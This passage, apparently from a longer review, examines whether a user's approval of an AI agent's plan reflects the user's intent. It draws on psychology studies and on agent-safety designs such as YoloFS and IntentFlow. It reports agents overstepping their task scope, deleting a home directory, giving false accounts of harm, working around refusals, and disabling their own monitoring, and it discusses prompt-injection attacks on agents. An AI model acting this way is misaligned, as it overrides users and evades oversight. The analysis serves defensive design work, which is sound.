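Imagine a planner that makes 20 flawed plans in every thousand, ten with obvious flaws and ten with subtle ones. Users catch 80% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 9 of the 20, or 45%. If training then removes nine of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones, users catch about 16% of the remaining 11. They now approve about nine flawed plans instead of eleven, but a company that still relied on the old detection rate would expect them to approve only six.

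Real users may also do better than people in experiments, because they know their own work and have to live with the results. The user in the event example might remember that the company never hires agencies, which no participant working on an invented task could know. One participant in the programming study said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that many of them have opinions about what they are shown.

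In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks. Three of the plans each contained a different believable mistake: a wrong step, a missing step, or some irrelevant steps. Asking people what a step took for granted made them less likely to rely on a flawed plan, which implies that some would otherwise have accepted one. But the researchers chose the tasks, the mistakes were not attacks, and participants saw a finished draft along with each plan. This is probably the closest evidence available, since no published study appears to have planted a step in plans that real users requested for their own work and counted how many users approved it.

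Researchers could run the missing study safely by adapting Anthropic's test. In that test, the researchers changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command that testers saw never ran. A new study could add a false step to the plan that a consenting user sees, record whether the user approves the plan, and have the agent carry out the original version.

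## Does saying yes show what the user wanted?

A user can understand all ten steps of the event plan and still approve something they would not have chosen. If the agent had asked "What should I do with the guest list?", the same user might have answered "Keep it inside the company." The view that an approved plan is the user's own depends on the yes expressing what the user wants, so it matters how often a yes has some other cause.

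Psychologists have studied several such causes. They mostly used flight displays, quiz questions, photographs and written drafts, so each result applies only partly to agents' plans.

### Following a machine against better evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known test of it in 1999, and Skitka describes the test in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered a red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and told them the map and gauges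 were always right.

The aid made two kinds of mistake over the 100 events:

- **No alert when one was due.** This happened six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Missing an event because the machine did not announce it is an error of omission.
- **A wrong recommendation.** This also happened six times, and each time the map or gauges contradicted the aid. The students followed it in an average of 3.92 cases, or 65%. These are errors of commission.

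The students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 against 83.7, because the aid was usually right. Relying on a good aid is sensible, which is partly why people keep relying on it when it fails.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a separate simulation, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown.

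Both errors could occur with a plan. A user who knows that their company never hires agencies might approve step seven anyway, which would be an error of commission. An error of omission would be failing to notice a missing step, such as asking the guests about allergies. The user might have included that question if they had written the plan, but ten sensible steps can look complete. But the students were busy with a tracking task and had only seconds to respond, while someone reading a plan can usually take as long as they like.

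More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered 30 difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

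Users of real agents often lack such feedback too. But the questions in this experiment were hard enough that people in a pilot study got fewer than half right. A user probably knows more about their own event than these participants knew about physics.

Expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

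People may follow advice more often when it is more detailed, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants given more detailed advice followed 77.4% of the correct suggestions, up from 67.8%, but rejected 35.4% of the wrong ones, down from 43.8%. An agent that explains every step might likewise get more approvals without each approval being better evidence of what the user wants.

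### Agreeing because someone asked

Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes to a proposal whatever its content. Survey researchers test for it by giving half a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If most people in both halves agree, some of them must have been willing to agree with either version. They may have wanted to be polite or to finish the survey sooner.

Politeness probably matters less with software, but a plan has the same form as an agree-or-disagree question. The user can approve "Send the guest list to the events agency" with just a yes, but has to think of an answer to "Who should get the guest list?", so that answer reveals more about what the user wants.

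A user may also have no answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

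In the experiment most like reading a plan, some participants saw an AI's answer without asking for it. They declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people with no AI. When participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, both groups declined a little more often (7% and 39%), but most of the effect remained.

This isn't acquiescence in the strict sense, because participants had to give an answer instead of agreeing to a statement. Film trivia also matters much less to people than their own work. But the experiment suggests how a plan could hide a user's doubts. If the user has never heard of an events agency, the honest response to step seven is "I don't know", and it would be useful to call the colleague. A plan that already contains an answer makes this response less likely, and the approval doesn't record that the user was unsure.

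### Keeping what is already there

A default is whatever happens if a person changes nothing. People often stick with defaults. Employees whose company automatically enrolls them in a pension tend to stay in it. In the study by Tang and colleagues, most people working alone kept harmful default settings.

Every step of a plan is a default in this sense. A user can accept a ten-step plan with one click, but removing one step takes a separate decision and some editing.

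The closest experiment on AI drafts is Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK each responded to three political proposals by rating how much they agreed, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

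Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. Yet readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writer's views as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when a paragraph was AI-assisted. Most participants did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning people about this effect did not reliably change how often they edited.

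So people approved text with a feature that many of them objected to. This is quite close to approving a plan, since they had a complete draft and permission to change it. However, a low editing rate doesn't show how much the default influenced them, because people also leave a draft alone when they like it. To separate the default's influence from people's preferences, researchers could give some people the AI's paragraph as a starting draft and have others choose between it and an equally polished alternative.

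### Defending a choice one did not make

Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose, suggests that asking a user for a reason may not help an agent much in finding out whether a yes was sincere.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

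Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting switches they reported only in an interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They noticed the switch no more often when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found the reasons participants gave for switched faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces the participants had chosen. Some participants mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

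The effect extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the face experiment ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switches but were too polite to object.

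A user who approved step seven might therefore explain that the agency needs the names to check guests in. The explanation would sound like evidence of an earlier intention, but the user might have thought of it only after clicking.

The choice of a face or a jam had low stakes, and someone who cares about guests' privacy may be harder to fool. But these participants had made their own choice a few seconds earlier, while a user reading a plan may have no earlier choice about the guest list for the step to contradict.

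### Whether suggestions change wants or only answers

In the cases so far, the user's answer did not match what they wanted. A suggestion might also change what they want. Experiments on writing with AI can distinguish these effects by measuring both what people write with an assistant and what they think after they stop using it.

In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, set up to argue for one side. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good for society, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

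The participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had used the assistant that favored social media, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The suggestions seem to have changed some opinions, but they affected people's writing much more, shifting it by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), compared with about 0.2 for survey answers. Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

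Later work found the same kind of shift on more contentious issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Suggestions during writing shifted attitudes more than reading prepared arguments did, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports, and warnings before or after the task did not prevent the shift.

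*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging a suggestion before they had finished their own thought, and then built on the suggestion. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the final essays even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

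The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Supporters of the first view similarly argue that the user could have struck out any step of a plan. These interviews suggest that people can have this freedom and feel that they are using it, yet follow the direction of the suggestions.

But clicking "approve" is less active than writing. The researchers think participants' attitudes shifted in the later experiments partly because they had effectively written the biased views themselves. A user who approves ten steps hasn't argued for any of them, so approving a plan may change their opinions less than using a writing assistant would.

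### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The best evidence that AI doesn't easily change what people want comes from a much longer experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had US voters use it for four weeks. They then divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

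| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that 40% of the people in the hidden-argument group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added site features to encourage talk about the economy. But those who did encounter it moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open-argument group.

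These results are reassuring about an agent that drops occasional hints over weeks of ordinary use, but less so about a plan, which the user has to deal with before the work can start. The same researchers found that a covert slant had more effect when the task itself led people to the subject. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favorably. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

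Still, step seven contains no argument. It is much shorter than the mentions of basic income, which had little effect on opinions, and it is unlikely to change what the user thinks about sharing guests' data. The greater risk is that the user accepts the step without changing their opinion. An agent's suggestions could therefore have a large effect on what users approve even if they have little effect on what users think.

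### Forming an intent by reading the plan

These worries apply only if the user wanted something in particular before seeing the plan, and often they didn't. The user in the event example probably had no opinion about when the speakers should send their slides. They saw Friday in the plan, thought it seemed fine, and agreed. A diner who reads a menu and orders soup may not have arrived wanting soup, but it is still their choice.

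Some of the same experiments support this more favorable reading. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form detailed intentions, but caution against assuming that they do so in everyday decisions. If a user had no detailed intention before seeing the plan, the plan can't have distorted it.

The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. They had already put their opinions into their own words, so convenience doesn't easily explain the preference. In just over half of those cases, one reason they gave was that the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better. Perhaps it helped them work out what they thought, as a good editor might. The researchers found that it also made the writers seem more extreme, but that doesn't show the writers were wrong about everything else in it.

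A proposal can prompt a person to form an intent that is still their own, which is compatible with Wang and colleagues' argument that intent can only originate in the human. Most people make decisions at work by responding to others' proposals, and it would be strange to say that none of those decisions are their own.

The favorable reading is most convincing for details that are a means to an end. Before seeing any plan, the user had broader aims, such as a well-run event and privacy for the guests. They can reasonably let the plan settle details that serve those aims, such as the Friday deadline and the reminder to the guests.

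Step seven is different in the version where the agent misread the colleague's note, because the user would have wanted the guests' names to stay inside the company. If the user thought about privacy and decided that a smooth check-in mattered more, their yes expresses a change of mind. If they didn't think about privacy at all, their yes is weak evidence that they no longer wanted it.

### Telling the two readings apart

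An experiment could test whether plans help users form an intent or lead them away from the one they had. It would need to measure more than approval:

| What researchers would measure | If the plan helped users form an intent | If the plan led them away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that users record before seeing the plan | Approved steps serve these goals or fill gaps in them | Users approve steps that conflict with these goals |
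| Responses to rival plans | Users with both plans in front of them are happy with either, or pick the one that others approved | Users with both plans in front of them reject the one that others approved |
| What users choose weeks later | They choose the same step again | They choose differently, or regret approving it |

Researchers should record people's goals before they use an AI assistant, because their memories of those goals can change. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of their experiment to ask participants what they had thought before writing, since asking earlier might have committed them to a position. The answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant participants had used, although the assistant could not have affected what they thought before using it.

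*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* shows why it helps to record people's answers before they see an AI's. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3% where it agreed. Without the first answers, nobody could have told which final answers came from the AI. Writing down goals before seeing a plan might also make users more careful with it, so a randomly chosen half of them should skip that step for comparison.

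Showing users different plans would test how much the plan they approve depends on which one the agent proposes. One group could see a plan that sends the guest list to the agency, and another a plan that keeps the list inside the company and has staff check guests in. Suppose 80% approve the first plan and 75% approve the second. If the groups are large and randomly assigned, at least 55% of users (80 + 75 − 100) would approve whichever plan they were shown.

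That wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, because a person can find both plans acceptable. A third group should therefore see both plans and choose one. Suppose 90% of them chose to keep the list inside the company. Then only 10% of users would prefer to send it, even though 80% approved sending it when they saw only that plan. At least 70 of every 80 approvals would have come from people who would have chosen the other plan. If the third group instead split evenly and didn't much mind either way, the plan would only have decided something on which users had no strong preference.

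Regret is harder to measure. People sometimes defend choices they never made, so asking "Are you happy with your decision?" could make approvals look better than they were. Researchers could instead show users both versions of the step several weeks later, explain who asked for the step and where the list would go, and have them choose again without reminding them which version they approved. They would also need to compare users who approved different plans, because someone whose event went badly for unrelated reasons may regret every step.

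## Does the agent then do what the user approved?

Suppose the user in the event example reads all ten steps, understands them and wants every one done. They have still approved only a list of sentences. The agent has to turn "Pay the deposit for the projector" into a transfer of a particular sum to a particular account, and it can get this wrong even if the user made no mistake. The user's intent determines the result only if the approved text determines what happens.

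The agent often doesn't do what the user approved. A step in the plan can be too general to determine the action, or it can describe the action but not its effect. Circumstances can also change between the approval and the action.

### Steps that leave the action open

Even a clear step leaves a lot for the agent to decide:

| Approved step | What the words settle | What the agent still has to decide |
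|---|---|---|
| Order lunch for forty people | The number of meals | The caterer, the menu and the price |
| Pay the deposit for the projector | What the payment is for | The amount, the account and the cancellation terms |
| Send the guest list to the events agency | Which list to send and what kind of company gets it | The address, and whether to include phone numbers |
| Put the speakers' arrival times in the shared calendar | What to enter and where | Who can see the entries |

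If a plan says only to order lunch for forty people, an agent can follow it by spending €300 or €3,000. The user surely had some limit in mind, but the plan doesn't include it, so nobody could tell from the plan alone that the agent had exceeded it.

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. The agent can't state the deposit until it has opened the invoice, and checking a plan that settled every detail might take the user almost as long as doing the work. Vagueness is also harmless where the user has no preference, for example about which caterer delivers. But the plan doesn't show which details the user is happy to delegate and which they would want to decide.

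Software can also restrict which tools, folders or websites the agent can use. These limits are precise, but they rarely match the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project.

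In both cases the agent stayed within its permissions but went beyond its task. The interviewees had limited the agent through both the permissions they set and the task they requested, but the software enforced only the permissions. Yet people also consider the task when they decide what to allow. In the survey, 67.3% of those who answered questions about permissions said they were less likely to grant a permission request that didn't fit the task.

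The interviews don't show how common such overreach is. Salerno and colleagues dropped a survey question about unexpected behavior because the preset answers seemed too restrictive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication. It analyzes 290 public reports about agents misusing files on people's computers, and in 50 of them the agent went beyond the scope of its task. In one case, a user asked for a file in the project, and the agent searched the user's entire home directory.

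### Descriptions that leave out the effect

Step five, correcting the start time on the event page, looks harmless, but it would send an email to every registered guest if the page automatically announces time changes. The agent would be doing exactly what the plan described, but the user wouldn't know about the emails, and the agent might not either.

Programmers often meet this problem in permission prompts, which usually show the command an agent will run if the user approves. A command is much more exact than a step in a plan, because it is the text the computer will execute. Even so, it can reveal little about what will happen. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

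The effect can also differ from what the agent itself intended. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems that symbol stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead.

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage. Zhong and colleagues labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the whole set and reviewed its output.

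The researchers found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no real decision to examine. In the other 25, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so the user decided without the information that mattered. Six of the 80 reports also involved such a prompt.

A user who asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file got a prompt containing a script of several commands. The prompt also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can edit many other files. A user who chose that option would have agreed to far more than the one-word change they requested.

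These are public complaints and security reports, and people have little reason to report a prompt that worked. The reports therefore can't show how often approval goes wrong in ordinary use, but they do show that a person can read a truthful prompt carefully and still not learn what they are allowing. This happened to one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues, who approved an action expecting one thing and saw the agent do another.

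Users also cannot rely on the agent to tell them afterwards. In the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. The last step of the event plan, telling the colleague that everything is done, is therefore poor evidence that the other nine steps went as described.

### Reviewing the effect instead of the description

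One remedy is to let the agent work first and ask the user to approve the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this in four stages:

1. The agent runs its commands without asking about each one, and YoloFS stores every change separately from the user's real files.
2. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can undo a mistake and try again.
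3. When the agent has finished, the user sees a list of the files it added, changed, deleted or renamed.
4. The user accepts or discards the changes. The agent cannot accept its own work.

The user no longer has to predict what a script will do, because the list shows what it did. But once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

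In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the task, but YoloFS held them back so that a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less user input.

A user might not have rejected the three remaining changes, since the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that people who review finished code miss many faults. But the user would at least have had the evidence on the screen.

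Most of the event plan doesn't involve files on the user's computer. But an agent could leave an email in the outbox, where the user could check the real address and attachment before it goes. That would be much better than approving "send the guest list to the events agency", though no preview can cover everything that follows, such as what the recipient does with the names.

### Changes after the approval

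Suppose the user approves the plan, and the agent then learns that the usual caterer is fully booked and finds another at twice the price. The new order still fits the words "order lunch for forty people", but the user approved those words assuming lunch would cost about what it did last time.

Sticking to the plan can be just as bad. If the colleague writes at noon that the event has moved to another building, an agent that still confirms the old room follows the approved plan but doesn't do what the user wants. An agent therefore needs some freedom to depart from its plan, but any such freedom weakens the claim that the user approved what it did.

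The meaning of a step can also change while its wording stays the same. "The guest list" refers to a file, and the colleague may add a column of dietary and medical needs to it after the user approves the plan. The agent then sends a version of the file that the user has never seen.

Over a long task, the agent may also lose track of its limits. Language models can take in only a certain amount of text, so software shortens the earlier parts of a long session to make room. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an instruction was lost this way, and 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction. They note that a better model alone can't solve the problem of lost instructions, because the model no longer has them to follow. If the user had approved the event plan with the comment "but keep the guests' phone numbers private", the agent might be working without that comment by step seven.

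Users may also be unable to tell whether an agent has respected a refusal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex while debugging a program. After a while Codex stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

The user often wants the agent to find another way. An agent that isn't allowed to open the password file should still try to finish the job without it. But a user may also mean that the agent shouldn't do anything that requires the password, and the user has only the same "no" to express either meaning. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. In the event example, deleting step seven could mean "don't send the list to the agency" or "don't give the guests' names to anyone".

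### Scope and side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

A plan can't settle everything, so whether the agent does what the user approved depends heavily on how it fills the gaps. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, covers how they should fill such gaps.

According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model's own messages have no authority, and neither do the emails and web pages it reads unless someone with authority delegates it to them. A plan is one of the model's own messages, so under these rules it is only a proposal until the user approves it. The approval is a user message, so it can give the plan the user's authority. If the user just says "yes" to a ten-step plan, the agent has to judge how much authority that answer delegates to the steps.

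OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The new version puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand what people intend so that they can handle situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

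These aims can conflict. Suppose the agent is about to order lunch for forty and notices that fifty-five guests have registered. Ordering forty meals follows the plan literally, while ordering fifty-five relies on a guess about what the user would want. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, and can raise the point, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made. So the agent should mention the fifty-five guests and let the user choose.

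The same version tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and to ask for clarification when they need it. An agent that did this well would have asked the user which list the colleague meant before writing step seven. Models also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, so if the user deletes step seven, the agent shouldn't ask the colleague to send the guest list instead.

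OpenAI's main rule on side effects, "Control and communicate side effects", used to be a root-level rule, which no user could override. It is now a user-level rule, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that the AI model Opus identified no functional difference, given what users could already do.

The change could matter for approved plans. If a plan includes the line "make any related changes without reporting them", and the user's approval makes that line the user's own instruction, the agent might treat it as an explicit override. A protection that the user can switch off is only as strong as the test of what counts as the user's instruction, so laundering could also be used to switch it off.

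A related rule, still at the root level, is that a model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent therefore shouldn't email the guest list on the assumption that the guests are probably invented. In the new version, minimizing harm also covers the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If the event page's settings show that a new start time triggers an email to every guest, this principle gives the agent a reason to warn the user first.

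All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company has admitted that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

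### Confirming a payment

Banks have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for years. A customer who enters a code to confirm a payment needs to know that nobody can use the code for a different payment. The European Union's technical standards for confirming payments (Delegated Regulation 2018/389) address this. As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the code for a remote payment must be tied to a specific amount and payee. The payer must see both while confirming, and the code becomes invalid if either changes.

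Under this rule, the agent at step six would open the invoice and prepare a transfer of €150 to the projector company. The user would see the sum and the company's name, then confirm. If the company then raised the deposit to €180, or someone changed the payee, the confirmation would lapse and the agent would have to ask again. The user would have approved one specific payment and wouldn't have to wonder whether the approval covered a later change.

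The rule can be short because two facts capture most of what matters about a payment. Other actions can't be covered by so few facts. For the guest list, the user would need to see at least the recipient's address and the file's contents. For the event page, they would need to know about the automatic emails, which aren't part of the edit.

Kodathala and colleagues extend the idea to agents in general. On their criterion, an approval protects an action only if it meets two conditions. Someone who has taken control of the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must specify exactly the action that the software carries out. A "yes" typed in a chat that the agent can also write to would fail the first condition. Approval of the ten-step plan would fail the second, because many actions fit each step.

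They also found that language models acting as approvers caught far more harmful requests when trusted software built the display from the actual action than when the agent described the action. No people took part, so it isn't clear how much such a display would help a human user.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a 2025 set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, has users sign statements of intent. Kodathala and colleagues list the protocol among earlier designs that tie an approval to the details of an action. A digital signature lets people check later that the user's key signed this particular text and that nobody has altered it since.

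The signature is better evidence of the user's intent if the user drafted the statement. If the user wrote "lunch for forty, no more than €600", the signed text records an instruction in the user's own words. If an agent drafted the same sentence from a conversation and the user signed it, the user has approved another agent-written proposal. They may have overlooked the limit or accepted it only because it was already there, and the signature wouldn't show this.

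Exact confirmation can also require many prompts. The details of an action usually become available only just before the agent takes it, so the user can't confirm them all when approving the plan. A ten-step plan could require ten separate confirmations, and Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated.

A user can approve something they don't want even when the agent does exactly what it showed them. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

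Suppose step seven ended with an exact confirmation, showing the file, the number of names in it and the full address. If the agent had misread the colleague's note, the screen would still be accurate. The user would approve sending the guest list to the agency, the agent would do exactly that, and the colleague would still be waiting for a list of equipment. If an outsider had planted the request, the screen would show the outsider's address, and a user who had never seen the agency's real address might confirm it.

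The company would then have reliable proof that the user approved sending those names to that address. This would help determine whether the agent exceeded its instructions, and would rule out a later substitution. It would not show that the user knew whose address it was, or that they wanted the guests' names to leave the company.

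## Can approval be changed so that it carries more of the user's intent?

Exact confirmation still depends on what the user knows and has thought about. Researchers and companies have also tried to improve approval by changing what happens before the agent writes a plan, what the plan shows, what the user must do before agreeing, and how many decisions reach the user.

### Stating goals and limits first

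If a user says what they want before seeing a plan, the software can check the plan against that statement. The plan can't have influenced it, and the user had no ready-made answer to accept.

Agents need such statements because they often guess when a request is unclear. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, most of which left something open, such as which item to change. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. The researchers turned off permission prompts, so the results don't show how many of these actions a user would have stopped.

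In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding the missing limits to the request. They had three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, do 128 tasks, such as deleting old files, and then repeat them with a short statement of what the agent could change. One statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user named Alex and to one part of the software.

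Without these statements, the three agents made changes outside the intended limits in 13, 54 and 24 of the 128 tasks. With them, no agent even proposed such a change. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to files it had no permission to change.

This is a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key. Real users have to think of the limits themselves. The user in the event example might set a budget for lunch but not mention the guests' names, because the user doesn't expect anyone to ask for the names. If the agent suggested the limits, they would have the same weakness as its plan.

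### IntentFlow

Software can check each detail of an agent's action against the user's request. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built a system called IntentFlow that does this. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, so a check only on where the address came from would let the email go to the wrong people.

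IntentFlow sits between the agent and its tools, and works as follows:

1. A language model turns the user's request into an "intent contract", a record of the action the user authorized and details such as the recipient or file location. A directory translates phrases like "my manager" into addresses.
2. When the agent proposes an action, IntentFlow traces each detail to its source, such as the request, an internal document or a document containing an attack.
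3. It checks the details that determine whom or what the action affects, such as an email's recipient and attachment. Each must match the contract or appear in the request, and must come from an acceptable source. Other details, such as the body of an email, can come from documents.
4. It allows the action, blocks it, rewrites part of it or asks the user. The strictest result for any detail decides.
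5. It computes a digital fingerprint of an allowed action and checks it again just before the tool runs, so that nothing can change in between.

Ameur and colleagues compared IntentFlow with a version that checked only where each detail came from:

| Test | Source check alone | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 200 | 101 (50.5%) | 24 (12.0%) |
| Unauthorized details from trusted sources that got through, out of 50 | 50 | 0 |
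| Harmless tasks completed, out of 200 | 200 | 200 |

All 24 successful attacks changed what an email, calendar event or file said, not where it went. Suppose the user in the event example had asked the agent to send the agency the equipment list. IntentFlow should stop the agent from attaching the guest list instead, but it might not stop the agent from pasting the guests' names into the email.

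The actual request, to work through the to-do list in an email, doesn't name a recipient, so IntentFlow would have to block step seven or ask the user. In a test of 30 harmless requests that involved contacting a database or online service, IntentFlow completed only 14 when it blocked every case it couldn't resolve. It completed 28 when it could ask the user about those cases, but the researchers assumed that the user always answered correctly. The system thus depends most on the user's judgment when the request is vague.

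The main tests also gave IntentFlow correct contracts and identified the documents that contained attacks. When a language model wrote the contracts for the 400 tasks in the main test, none of IntentFlow's decisions changed, but Ameur and colleagues caution that these tasks hardly tested that part of the system. IntentFlow also relies on information about which details of each tool matter. When it had to infer this for unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of the critical details.

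### PlanGuard

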